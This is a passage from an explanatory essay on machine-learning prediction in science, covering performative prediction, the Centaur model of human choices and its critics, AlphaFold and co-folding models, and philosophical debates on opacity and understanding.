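Such a contest would need to score average effects as well as predictions for individuals. A model could estimate the average effect of the money exactly and still have an R squared of 0.2, because it would have no more information than before about deaths in the family or video games in the basement.

### When people react

Unlike a planet's orbit, people's behavior can change in response to a published prediction. Pardo-Guerra, a sociologist at the University of California San Diego, thinks this limits what machine learning can do for social science. Pardo-Guerra's essay, published in *Sociologica* in August 2026, draws on the philosopher Ian Hacking's idea of a looping effect, in which classifying people changes them. Categories such as race and class also mean different things in different places. The British and American censuses classify race differently,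 and someone's experience of race in Brazil may have little in common with someone else's in Texas. A model learns from categories fixed when the data were collected, and Pardo-Guerra argues that more data won't solve this because social categories shift by nature.

This is a good reason to expect a model to fail when applied to another country or generation, but a weaker reason to expect it to fail next year. Pardo-Guerra acknowledges that race, class and gender remain useful predictors, so these categories must change slowly enough for a model to be useful for a while. The argument also doesn't explain the low scores in the Fragile Families Challenge, where the held-out families came from the same cities and years as the others.

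People can react much faster to predictions that affect them. Suppose that a lender has 1,000 applicants. The 600 who have a landline telephone default on 5% of their loans, and the 400 who don't default on 15%. The lender starts charging people more if they don't have a landline. Half of them get one without changing how they handle money. The default rate among landline owners rises to 7.5%, because the group now includes 200 people who still default at a rate of 15%. If the rest get landlines too, the rate reaches 9%, the average for all applicants, and having a landline no longer helps predict who will default. Juan Perdomo and colleagues described this kind of problem mathematically in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a model stable if refitting it to the data produced by its own use gives the same model.

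The lender's pattern disappeared because having a landline was only a sign that someone would repay and did not help them do so. If the lender had instead favoured people with steady jobs, and if steady jobs do help people repay, then applicants who found one to get a cheaper loan would have become better borrowers, and the link between jobs and repayment would have survived.

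## Centaur: a language model fitted to psychology experiments

Predicting a teenager's grades from childhood surveys has proved very hard. It is much easier to predict which button a volunteer will press next in a laboratory experiment, because there are only a few buttons and the volunteer has usually pressed them many times already. Psychologists have models for many such experiments, but most cover a single kind of task. In July 2025 a team led by Marcel Binz at Helmholtz Munich, a German research centre, published Centaur, a language model that covered a wide range of tasks and usually predicted choices better than the specialised models.

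### How the team built it

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, transcribed 160 published experiments into plain English. Their data set, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Each transcript covers one person's whole session. One begins with instructions for a game with two slot machines, followed by a line for each turn that gives the machine the person chose and the points they received. Brackets mark the person's choices.

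The team started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They kept those parameters frozen and added small corrections, a method called low-rank adaptation. Each layer of Llama multiplies its input X by a large table of numbers W, and the correction adds a second term:

output = XW + scale × X·L₁·L₂

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. L₁ (1,000 by 8) and L₂ (8 by 1,000) hold only 16,000 between them. The corrections came to 0.15% of Llama's parameters, and training them took five days on one graphics processor. The training counted errors only on people's choices, not on the instructions or the payouts.

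The measure of fit is the negative log-likelihood, which is the average over all choices of

−ln(probability the model gave to the choice the person made)

Lower scores are better. A model that gives each of two options a 50% chance scores 0.69, and one that gives 90% to the option the person chose scores 0.11. A confident mistake raises the score sharply, to 4.6 if the model gave the chosen option only 1%.

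### Results on new people and new tasks

The team trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They compared it with unmodified Llama and with 14 specialised models from psychology and statistics. Several of these describe how people learn from rewards, using a rule such as

V ← V + α(r − V)

where V is the value a person attaches to a slot machine, r is its latest payout and α is a learning rate. If V is 0.5 and the machine pays 1, a learning rate of 0.5 raises V to 0.75, and the person becomes likelier to choose that machine again. This is a small mechanistic model, because V and α stand for things that are supposed to exist in the person.

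| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, experiments in the training data | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur predicted the choices of new people better than the specialised models did in all but one experiment. Its score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64% for the choice the person made, compared with 57% for the specialised models.

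The comparison put the specialised models at a disadvantage, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Psychologists normally fit these models to each person separately, because people learn at different speeds, but here the team fitted one set of parameters to everybody. Centaur could adjust to each person, because it was given the transcript of what that person had done so far.

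The other rows of the table come from experiments outside the training data. In the familiar task, people choose a vehicle that usually takes them to a certain place, then look for a reward there. Psych-101 has a version with spaceships, and the test used magic carpets. The specialised model did poorly on the game with three slot machines because its parameters came from a game with two. It scored 0.98, not far from the 1.10 for guessing. Centaur also clearly beat Llama on five of six further kinds of experiment, but its lead on the sixth could have been due to chance.

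A later study suggests that training on Psych-101 helps less with new experiments than with new people. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models in the same way. On new people, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur if its corrections were large enough. All fourteen beat the best untrained model on new people, but only three did so on 18 experiments from outside the training data. Larger models did better on the new experiments, so Centaur, which is larger than any of the fourteen, may do better than these results imply. The largest of them had 14 billion parameters.

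### Brain scans

The team also tested whether Centaur's internal activations match brain activity. They used scans of 94 people who had each made 300 choices in the magic-carpet task or an abstract version of it. For each person and brain region, they fitted a linear regression to predict the region's activity from the activations, then tested it on scans left out of the fitting. Centaur's activations predicted brain activity better than Llama's in every layer they compared, and a specialised model's variables did much worse. In a second set of scans, of five people reading sentences, the gain over Llama was very small (0.007 in correlation) and not statistically significant in any single layer.

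These results are weak evidence that Centaur works as a brain does. Its best predictions were for the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, the hand participants used to press the buttons in the scanner. Binz and colleagues suggest that Centaur did well there because it predicts choices well. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that this may explain the whole result, since anything that tracks the task closely will correlate with a brain doing the task. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) found that language models not fine-tuned on the task matched brain scans about as well.

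### What the team claimed

The 2024 preprint called Centaur "a foundation model of human cognition" in its title and, according to Orr and colleagues, presented it as the first true unified model of human cognition. The *Nature* version is more careful. It describes Centaur as able to "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language" and calls building such a model an important step towards a unified theory. It concludes that fitting data is a promising way to search for general models of cognition, and that the next step is to turn Centaur "into a unified theory of human cognition". So the published claim is that Centaur is a general model of behaviour from which someone might develop a theory. Orr and colleagues note a bolder claim in the supplement, that Centaur is the first model to meet most of the criteria for a theory of mind set out by Allen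 Newell, a founder of cognitive science. They dispute this, partly because one criterion is learning from the environment and Centaur's parameters no longer change.

### Taking the task away

If Centaur predicts choices by working out what the task requires, it should do badly without a task description. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could still beat specialised models when it was given no task description. On some other tasks, it did worse than those models when the person's earlier choices were removed.

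Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best. In one of them, people decide which trees to plant in two gardens and learn from the points they win. Liu and Ding changed the transcripts in three ways:

- They deleted the instructions and kept the record of each turn.
- They deleted everything except the letters of the buttons the person had pressed.
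- They replaced the instructions with an order always to output J at the opening bracket.

Without instructions, or with the misleading order, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. With only the letters, it beat them on two. It always did best with the original text. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

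The order to output J is a weaker test than it looks. The team had trained Centaur to predict what a person did next, and the record showed a person who kept pressing other buttons. Even someone who understood the order would predict that this person would keep ignoring it. Deleting the instructions is also inconclusive, because the record still describes each tree and the points it earned. The result with only the letters is harder to explain away, because a string of letters contains nothing about trees.

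An appendix to the *Nature* paper also shows how much Centaur relies on a person's earlier choices. For two experiments, one on gambles and one on choosing between money now and money later, the team estimated a noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given how inconsistent people are. Centaur scored far above the ceiling because it used the person's earlier answers, which the estimate had ignored. When the team gave Centaur each question on its own, it fell to about half the ceiling, level with the specialised models, so its whole lead in these two experiments came from the earlier answers. A psychologist would also use the fact that someone who has refused nine gambles out of ten will probably refuse the next, so Centaur's use of earlier answers need not be mindless copying.

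Oh and Gobet tested eight of their own models on 27 experiments, removing more of the transcript at each step. They measured how much of the advantage over guessing survived:

retention = (guessing score − score on changed text) / (guessing score − score on original text)

| What the model received | Retention |
|---|---|
| Original transcript | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Also no content, so that "50 points" becomes "some points" | −0.12 |
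| A minimal list of the buttons and the person's choices | −0.26 |

A negative number means the model did worse than guessing. The models therefore relied heavily on what people saw and won, and Oh and Gobet conclude that choice history alone can't account for their accuracy. They say Xie and Zhu's result for choice history alone holds in the two sequential tasks those researchers examined, but not on average. The conclusion is sound for these models, but part of the loss may come from the unfamiliar wording, since text full of "some points" is unlike anything in the training data. The table therefore doesn't show how well earlier choices can predict the next one. Measuring that would require a model trained only on choice history.

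### Predicting the next choice and playing the whole game

A model can predict somebody's next choice very well without containing anything about why people choose. Suppose that two slot machines swap their odds halfway through a game of 100 turns. A player stays with machine 1 for 55 turns, realises that it has stopped paying, and uses machine 2 for the other 45. A copying model ignores the payouts and always gives 95% to whatever the player did last. From turn 2 onwards it is right 98 times and wrong once, and it scores

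(98 × 0.051 + 1 × 3.0) / 99 ≈ 0.08

A learning model tracks the payouts and assigns a 90% probability to the machine with the better recent record. Even if the player always chooses that machine, the learning model scores 0.11, which is worse than the copying model's score.

The result is very different when the two models play the game themselves. The copying model leaves its machine about once in twenty turns, whatever the machine is paying. Averaged over many games, it splits its turns evenly between the machines, both before and after the odds change. The learning model moves to machine 2 soon after the change, as people do.

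Predicting the next choice is easier because the player's real choices keep correcting the model. By turn 57 the transcript shows that the player has moved, so the copying model only has to follow, whereas a model that plays alone has to make the move itself. Its choices also determine its payouts, so an early mistake can affect the rest of the game, much as small errors built up when the orbit models forecast from their own outputs.

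Namazova and colleagues gave Centaur this harder test on three tasks. In a game like the one above, Centaur predicted a simulated learner's next choice better than Llama did. But when it played alone, it adapted to the change less than Llama did, and in some runs it kept choosing the old machine to the end. In the horizon task, people choose between two machines for either one more turn or six, and they explore more when they have six. Centaur's own play did not show this difference, although the task was in its training data. The third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was not in the training data. In it, people have to work out a hidden rule for matching cards and notice when the rule changes. Centaur made far more errors than people did, and a specialised model predicted and played better than Centaur.

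Binz and colleagues had run tests of this kind, with better results. In the horizon task, Centaur's average reward was 54.12 and people's was 52.78. The team counted a gap of up to 3 points as equivalent, a generous margin given that the standard deviation among people was 2.90. Similar totals can hide different patterns of play, but the team also reported that Centaur was about as inclined as people to explore the less familiar machine, which is harder to reconcile with what Namazova and colleagues found. In the spaceship task, Centaur reproduced the spread among people, some of whom repeat a choice that was rewarded while others work out which spaceship leads where. So Centaur can generate some human patterns, but a researcher who wants to use it in place of volunteers has to check each task separately.

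### Superhuman memory and the missing mechanism

Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, looked for behaviour in Centaur that no person could produce. In a Psych-101 experiment, people repeat lists of digits, and Centaur predicted their accuracy better than the specialised model. Bowers (2025) reported online that when the group gave Centaur longer lists, it sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly, whereas most people fail at fewer than ten. When asked to respond within a millisecond in a reaction-time task, it did so accurately.

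These failures involve conditions far outside the training data, and nobody would use Centaur to study lists of 256 digits. They still matter because a theory of memory should explain why people forget. A model with a limited store of digits would fail on long lists, as people do, even if fitted only to short ones.

Orr and colleagues make the argument more general. Established theories of the mind, such as the computer models Soar and ACT-R, rule out some results. Neither model allows memories to grow stronger the longer they go unused, or people to do better on longer lists of words. Centaur's method could fit such data as easily as real data, so a good fit reveals little about how minds work. Orr and colleagues also can't name a theory of the mind that would have been refuted if Centaur had predicted badly.

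They also point out that Llama has about 7,000 parameters for every choice in Psych-101. This overstates the room for memorising the data, because Centaur's training adjusted only 0.15% of those parameters, or about ten for every choice. Testing the model's predictions on new people would also have exposed simple memorising. The objection about what the model rules out still seems right, because it does not depend on the number of parameters.

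Da Pelo and colleagues call the underlying mistake the ascription fallacy, which is explaining a machine's human-like answers with the theory that explains the human ones. Russ Poldrack, a cognitive scientist at Stanford who reviewed the Centaur paper for *Nature*, was more positive. He told The New York Times in *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All* that Centaur was "pretty impressive" because it could do so many kinds of task.

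### The team's response

Binz and colleagues had expected resistance, and their paper recalls an old worry that established researchers would attack a unified model like "killer bees". Live Science sent them questions about Liu and Ding's study for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, but they did not answer. Binz did give Namazova's group feedback and answer questions from Oh and Gobet.

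The *Nature* paper tests whether any extra training would have helped. The team tried versions of Llama that other developers had fine-tuned for following instructions, role-playing or reasoning, and none predicted human behavior better than plain Llama.

The team has since built a larger dataset, Psych-201, with 208,021 participants and 25.9 million responses, including studies of children and of people from more cultures. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced the dataset and used it to show that the training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant makes its behaviour less like people's. Each person in Psych-201 still takes part in only one experiment, as Oh and Gobet note, so researchers can't use it to test whether a model has learned something about a person that carries over from one task to another. *Cross-Centaur*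 (October 2026) sets up that test by giving a model someone's choices in one task and having it predict the same person's choices in another, where copying the earlier choices would help little.

### Using Centaur to improve a theory

Researchers can use a fitted model that explains nothing to find gaps in their own theory. If the model correctly predicts a choice that the theory gets wrong, the theory has missed something predictable. Psychologists call this method scientific regret minimization. It predates Centaur, but it used to require a huge data set for each task. For example, Oh and Gobet describe a network trained on 82.8 million moves in a game of four-in-a-row, which exposed failures in a theory of how people plan.

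Binz and colleagues tried it on an experiment with fewer than 100 participants. People chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts approved of them. The experts' ratings were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. The team proceeded as follows:

1. They asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons in text, to explain the participants' choices. It suggested that people pick the product with more approvals and, if there is a tie, follow the best expert.
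2. They turned this into a formula and scored it with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower is better. The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5.
3. They looked at the ten choices where Centaur did best compared with the rule. In all of them, the person had chosen the product with fewer approvals, but a better expert had approved of it.
4. They replaced the strict rule with a blend of counting approvals and trusting the best expert. The new formula scored 71.7.

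In the new formula, x₁ is 1 if the best expert approved and 0 otherwise, and x₂, x₃ and x₄ do the same for the others. Each person has a number σ between 0 and 1:

score = σ(x₁ + x₂/2 + x₃/4 + x₄/8) + (1 − σ)(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)

People tend to choose the product with the higher score. The best expert outweighs the other three together in the first bracket, and all four count equally in the second. If the first and fourth experts approve of product A, and the second, third and fourth approve of B, the old rule picks B, by three approvals to two. The new formula gives A the higher score when σ is above 0.8, so it can account for a participant who chose A.

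This is a real gain. Two numbers per person matched a model with 70 billion parameters, and anyone can read the formula. It is also a modest one. The ten choices that guided the revision came from the same participants whose choices the team used to score it, so the formula still needs testing on new people. The paper also concludes that people combine simple rules instead of adding up weighted ratings, but the formula can't show that, because multiplying it out gives

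score = x₁ + (1 − σ/2)x₂ + (1 − 3σ/4)x₃ + (1 − 7σ/8)x₄

This is a weighted sum. The team's comparison was evidence against only one set of weights (0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6), which was the same for everybody. Someone who mixes two rules would make the same choices as someone who adds up ratings with steeper weights, so this is another case of underdetermination.

Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, then used a language model to do the revising as well. They gave Qwen3-32B the code of a simple theory and the choices that Centaur predicted better than the theory did, asked for an improved version, and repeated this five times. They did ten runs from each of three starting theories. The resulting theories averaged 80.7, and the best scored 71.7. Several runs produced theories that give extra weight to the best expert, which suggests that the pattern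 in the choices is real. But all the runs used the same experiment, and none of them could distinguish between the two accounts of how people reach those choices.

Evidence about the process might do so. Someone who trusts the best expert can stop looking as soon as that expert prefers one product, but someone who adds up the ratings has to look at all eight. Orr and colleagues complain that the comparisons in the *Nature* paper left out records of eye movements and of people thinking aloud, which psychologists have collected for decades.

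## Protein structures: accurate prediction and the dispute over understanding

Centaur predicted people's choices better than theories written for single tasks, but few people had been waiting for a program that could do this. Biologists, by contrast, had wanted to predict the shapes of proteins for half a century. AlphaFold, a fitted model, now does this so well that it is probably the strongest case for prediction in science.

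A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, quickly and cheaply. Measuring the shape, for example by crystallising the protein and scattering X-rays off it, can take months or years. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence.

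### From sequence to shape

AlphaFold 2, the version from 2020, works roughly as follows:

1. It searches databases for similar sequences, mostly from other organisms, and lines them up so that matching positions fall in the same column. Biologists call the result a multiple sequence alignment. It can also use measured structures of related proteins as templates.
2. A neural network turns this material into estimates of how each pair of amino acids sits relative to each other.
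3. A second part of the network converts the estimates into positions for the atoms and gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. A score above 90 usually means that an experiment would find nearly the same position.

Every two years, teams in a contest predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, so the entrants cannot have seen the answers. In 2020 AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best team's was 2.8. AlphaFold 2 has since predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and a large share of those that researchers have compared with measurements were highly accurate. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks it fair to say that this record justifies believing its next prediction, at least as an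 excellent approximation. That is enough for a biologist who needs a protein's shape to plan an experiment.

### What related proteins reveal

Much of AlphaFold's accuracy comes from the alignment of related protein sequences. Suppose amino acids 12 and 47 touch in the folded protein and attract each other because 12 is positively charged and 47 is negatively charged. If a mutation makes 47 positive, they repel each other and the protein may stop working. A second mutation that makes 12 negative restores the attraction. Over millions of years, the two positions therefore tend to change together.

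An invented alignment of 1,000 related proteins shows how a program can detect this. In 500 of them, position 12 is positive and position 47 negative, and in the other 500 it is the other way round. If the two positions varied independently, each of the four combinations of charges would appear in about 250 proteins. Mutual information measures the departure from independence:

I = sum over all pairs (a, b) of p(a, b) · log₂[p(a, b) / (p(a)·p(b))]

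Each of the two observed pairs has a probability of 0.5, compared with the 0.25 expected by chance, so I = 2 × 0.5 × log₂(2) = 1 bit. Independent positions would score 0. A protein of 100 amino acids has 4,950 pairs. Knowing which pairs touch narrows down the protein's shape, much as a table of distances between towns lets someone draw a map.

The signal can mislead, because if A touches B and B touches C, then A and C may also vary together without touching. Earlier programs used statistical corrections to remove these indirect correlations. AlphaFold's network learned from thousands of measured structures how patterns in an alignment relate to a protein's shape. It still depends on those patterns, and its accuracy fell substantially when the alignment held fewer than about 30 sequences.

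The evolutionary record has the same kind of gap as the hospital records of pneumonia patients. It contains only proteins that worked well enough for the organism to survive and reproduce. An organism with a mutation that wrecks an essential protein leaves no descendants, so the mutation is missing from the record.

### How a chain folds

AlphaFold 2 predicts the final shape of a protein chain. Biologists also want to know how the chain folds, including which parts form first, why some chains misfold and cause disease, and how much of its time a protein spends in each of several shapes. Two chains could reach the same shape by different routes, one in a single step and the other through a half-folded stage, and a model fitted to final shapes would predict both equally well. According to notes from an episode of the AI podcast Latent Space, which make the same distinction, the field is still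 quite poor at modelling the folding process.

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, starts from a random cloud of atoms and removes the disorder step by step until a structure appears. These steps remove artificial noise, and nothing in the training requires them to match the order in which a real chain folds, although the process can look like folding.

AlphaFold might still have learned some physics. A protein chain settles into a shape with low energy. One speaker on the podcast suggested that the evolutionary statistics lead the model to the right low-energy region and that a "light understanding" of physics helps it find the lowest point there. James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov tested a similar idea in 2022. They gave AlphaFold 2 a sequence without the alignment of related sequences, together with candidate shapes from other programs, ranging from nearly right to badly wrong. AlphaFold's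 confidence was a good guide to which candidates were close to the true shape. They concluded that the network had learned an approximate energy function and needed the alignment mainly to find the right region to search. This is good evidence that AlphaFold learned more than how to match alignments to shapes, although ranking candidates for a final shape is much easier than describing how a protein moves.

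### Pockets that should no longer hold the molecule

Most drugs are small molecules that work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. AlphaFold 3 and similar programs, called co-folding models, predict the structure of the protein and the small molecule together, and they are very accurate on standard tests. Researchers usually count a prediction as correct if the molecule's atoms are, on a root-mean-square average, within 2 ångströms of their measured positions. By this measure, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of the molecules in one benchmark correctly without being told where the pocket was, compared with 38% for the best earlier method. Given the pocket, it placed more than 93% correctly, compared with about 60% for a traditional program that scores physical interactions.

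Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tried to find out whether this accuracy depended on the forces that hold a molecule in place. They took CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids in the pocket anchor it. They replaced all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch it, in three ways, and asked four co-folding models to predict the structure again. They also ran simulations that calculate the forces between atoms, to estimate how often ATP would stay in the pocket:

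| Replacement for the 11 amino acids | Time ATP stays bound in the simulations | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All place ATP in the pocket |
| Glycine, the smallest amino acid | 42% | All keep ATP there in much the same position |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and oily | 0% | Two keep ATP wholly inside, and two move it but stay close to the pocket |
| Amino acids with very different size and polarity | 0% | ATP stays in the original pocket |

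Some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on another protein, MEK1, with a drug molecule and a structure that none of the models had seen. Three of the four models placed the drug correctly and kept it in nearly the same position after every change, while the fourth never placed it correctly.

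They then tested the changes on 285 protein–molecule pairs with AlphaFold 3. For each change, more than half of the molecules that the model had originally placed correctly stayed in the same position. Among its more confident predictions, 78% were correct for the original proteins, and between 42% and 52% still placed the molecule in its original position after the pocket was altered.

The glycine test is weaker evidence than the other two, because in the simulations ATP stays bound to the glycine pocket 42% of the time. ATP can still bind to the protein's backbone, and nothing blocks it from entering the pocket, so a model that leaves it there may be right. The simulations are also models, and Masters and colleagues did not make the altered proteins in a laboratory.

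In another test, Masters and colleagues changed the small molecule. They added methyl groups (a carbon with three hydrogens) one at a time to glucose bound to an enzyme, which makes the glucose bulkier and less able to donate hydrogen bonds. AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out of the pocket, while Chai-1 moved it out at the first addition. Masters and colleagues say Chai-1 responded as expected, but in their simulations glucose with one added methyl group stayed bound 81% of the time, compared with 91% for ordinary glucose. Binding fell to 6% only after the second addition. Chai-1 therefore moved the glucose out too early, and AlphaFold 3 was arguably more accurate at the first addition.

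Masters and colleagues attribute the failure to the way the models use evolution. After 11 changes in a chain of about 300 amino acids, a database search will probably return the same related proteins as before. The alignment still describes a family of proteins that bind ATP, so the model predicts that the altered protein binds it too. The training data add to the problem, because nearly all the examples of a protein with a small molecule come from cases where the two did bind, and very few show molecules that do not fit. Low confidence scores could still have flagged the errors, but the models often gave impossible structures considerable confidence.

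According to *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026), AlphaFold 3 and the newer model Boltz-2 have similarly limited accuracy in predicting how changing one amino acid deforms a protein, particularly when the change has a strong effect.

### Unfamiliar molecules and newer models

In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) tested whether co-folding models do more than recall their training data. They used their own unpublished crystal structures of 489 molecules bound to Mac1, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. Most of the molecules differed considerably from anything in the training data. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each placed about 70% of them correctly, and Boltz-2 placed 53%. DOCK3.7, a program that scores physical interactions between the molecule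 and a fixed protein structure, placed 40%. AlphaFold 3's errors were not noticeably larger for molecules unlike those it had trained on.

The models already had access to data on this protein, though, since up to 326 of the team's earlier structures of Mac1 with small molecules were public before the models' training ended. All the new molecules also bind in the same place. The test therefore shows that the models can handle a new molecule in a well-known pocket. They do worse when the place where two molecules meet is also unfamiliar. *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* found that AlphaFold 3 is significantly less accurate for antibodies bound to their targets when the training data contains nothing similar.

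Kim and colleagues also found that AlphaFold 3 could place a molecule correctly but get the protein's response wrong. In 20 of the crystals, a loop of the protein had swung open by about 8 ångströms, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these openings. In another 19, a piece of the backbone had flipped. AlphaFold 3 predicted four of these flips, along with eight that had not happened. Contacts between neighbouring proteins in the crystal may have caused some of these changes, and no model could infer such effects from a single protein and molecule.

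Boltz's developers responded to the physical errors by adding "steering", which applies simple physical rules while the model is generating a structure, as *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) describes. Rules against overlapping atoms should remove many of the impossible structures, but the model might still place ATP in a pocket that no longer attracts it. *Boltz-1 as a force field* investigates whether the training objective and network design stop such models from learning physical laws.

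Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug-design company that developed AlphaFold 3 with Google DeepMind, accepts that AlphaFold 3 can perform poorly on structures unlike its training examples. Its newer system, IsoDDE, is more than twice as accurate on the hardest category of a benchmark built to test this. From the sequence of a protein called cereblon, IsoDDE also located a hidden pocket that experimenters had only recently discovered. It predicts binding strength more accurately than physics-based methods that start from crystal structures. These gains suggest that much of AlphaFold 3's weakness on unfamiliar proteins was specific to that model rather than common to fitted models. The company's announcement gives no results for deliberately ruined pockets, so it is unclear whether IsoDDE would correctly predict that a molecule no longer fits.

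### Correct shapes in the wrong proportions

A protein at body temperature keeps moving between shapes, and its function often depends on how much time it spends in each. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) examines the whole range of shapes that the model Boltz-2 can produce. Ordinary sampling rarely produces uncommon shapes, since a shape with a probability of 1 in 40,000 takes about 40,000 draws to appear. Hasyim's method steers the sampling towards uncommon shapes, then corrects for the steering to estimate how likely the unmodified model is to produce each one.

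The simplest case was chignolin, an artificial protein of ten amino acids. Boltz-2 found its folded shape but left it only 0.0025% of the time, whereas in experiments chignolin is unfolded about 45% of the time. Physicists convert such proportions into a difference in free energy:

ΔG = RT · ln(share folded / share unfolded)

At room temperature, where RT is about 0.59 kilocalories per mole, the experimental figure gives a free-energy difference of about 0.1 kilocalories per mole, so the two states are almost equally stable. The model's figure gives about 6.3. Boltz-2's training data included some information on the range of shapes proteins take, but most of the structures were of folded proteins.

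Results were more encouraging for EF-Tu, a bacterial protein that changes from a compact to an open shape as it delivers amino acids to the ribosome, where the cell builds proteins. When Hasyim gave Boltz-2 the protein without its usual partner molecules, the samples included a half-open shape unlike any in the training data. One standard method of calculating energies found a stable point there, but a second did not. Hasyim concludes that the model did more than reproduce the two known shapes.

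Boltz-2 badly misjudged how common the protein's shapes are. With the partner molecule GDP, the crystal structure is open, but the model gave the open shape a probability of about 0.0009%. Energy calculations did not explain why the open shape should be so rare. When the model did produce the open shape, it was accurate, so a drug designer relying on the model would know what the protein can look like but would misjudge which shape it usually takes.

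### Opacity and understanding

Anyone can download AlphaFold 2's code and its roughly 93 million parameters, but its workings are still opaque in a sense that the philosopher Paul Humphreys defined. A process is opaque to someone if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all the steps that matter to its result. Humphreys worried that machines that build their own representations of nature would push people out of the centre of science.

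Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, replies that this overlooks the other parts of the work that scientists still control. Ratti divides control into checking that a tool meets a field's standards and being able to follow how it reached its result. Biologists have plenty of the first kind over AlphaFold, since they choose the test proteins and measure their structures, but little of the second.

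Emily Sullivan, a philosopher of science, argued in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that opacity does not by itself prevent a model from helping people understand something. Understanding is limited instead by "link uncertainty", a lack of independent evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about. Sullivan contrasts two opaque image classifiers. One identifies skin cancer from photographs, and doctors have long had evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. The other is meant to detect people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, and the evidence for any such connection is poor.

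Blind contests and what biologists know about evolution give strong evidence linking AlphaFold's predictions to the final shapes of proteins. A biologist who sees from a predicted structure that a disease-causing mutation blocks a pocket has learned something about the disease, and does not need to know how the network worked out the structure, any more than a doctor needs to understand the software in an X-ray scanner. Such evidence is missing for the process of folding, because the network learned mainly from finished shapes. Masters and colleagues' results show that the evidence can also be narrow, since thousands of correct predictions for natural pockets are little evidence about pockets that evolution would have eliminated.

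Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart of the University of Bern replied in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022) that whether Sullivan's claim holds depends on what "understanding" means. They accept it for a weak kind of understanding but argue that our poor understanding of the networks does hinder the stronger kind, which comes with being able to explain a phenomenon. In the skin cancer case, the explanation of why a mole's appearance matters came from medicine, not from the network.

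Räz and Beisbart are right that AlphaFold doesn't explain why a given sequence produces a given shape. It predicts the shape, but a user who wants to know why can only point to the sequence alignment or run the network again with a different sequence. Their objection is weaker when the shape is the starting point of an explanation. A biologist explaining how a mutation causes a disease uses the structure as a fact, which could also have come from crystallography. So the dispute is partly about which question someone wants to answer.

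In *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (2021), Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that predictive accuracy and understanding trade off more generally. The paper looks at programs that translate the activity of brain cells into intended movements. Simple decoders, which treat the relationship as roughly linear, give scientists an idea of what the cells contribute. Neural networks decode movements more accurately but make the cells' contribution harder to see. Chirimuuta attributes the trade-off partly to the fact that the simplifications that make models intelligible also make them false in places.

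Protein folding illustrates the trade-off between accuracy and ease of understanding. Oily amino acids tend to gather inside a protein, away from the surrounding water. This rule is easy to grasp and explains a great deal about why chains fold, but nobody could use it to place atoms to within an ångström. AlphaFold can do that, but nobody can quickly grasp how. The trade-off is not universal. In the pneumonia data, a model that doctors could read predicted deaths slightly better than a random forest. In Masters and colleagues' study, physics-based simulations were better than the co-folding models at recognising that ATP would leave a disrupted binding pocket. The simulations are somewhat less accurate on ordinary cases and somewhat more accurate on unusual ones, so the apparent trade-off depends on which cases are tested.

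Simulations can also be hard to understand. They calculate the force on each atom in steps of about two millionths of a billionth of a second, so simulating one microsecond takes about 500 million steps. A researcher may know every law in the program and still be unable to say why a protein folded as it did.

### Understanding as a matter of degree

Sullivan, Räz, Beisbart and Chirimuuta ask whether the people who use a model understand. Freeborn asks instead whether the network does, and answers that it can, to a degree. On this account, a system understands a property of something if it meets four conditions:

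- It contains an adequate model of some aspect of that thing.
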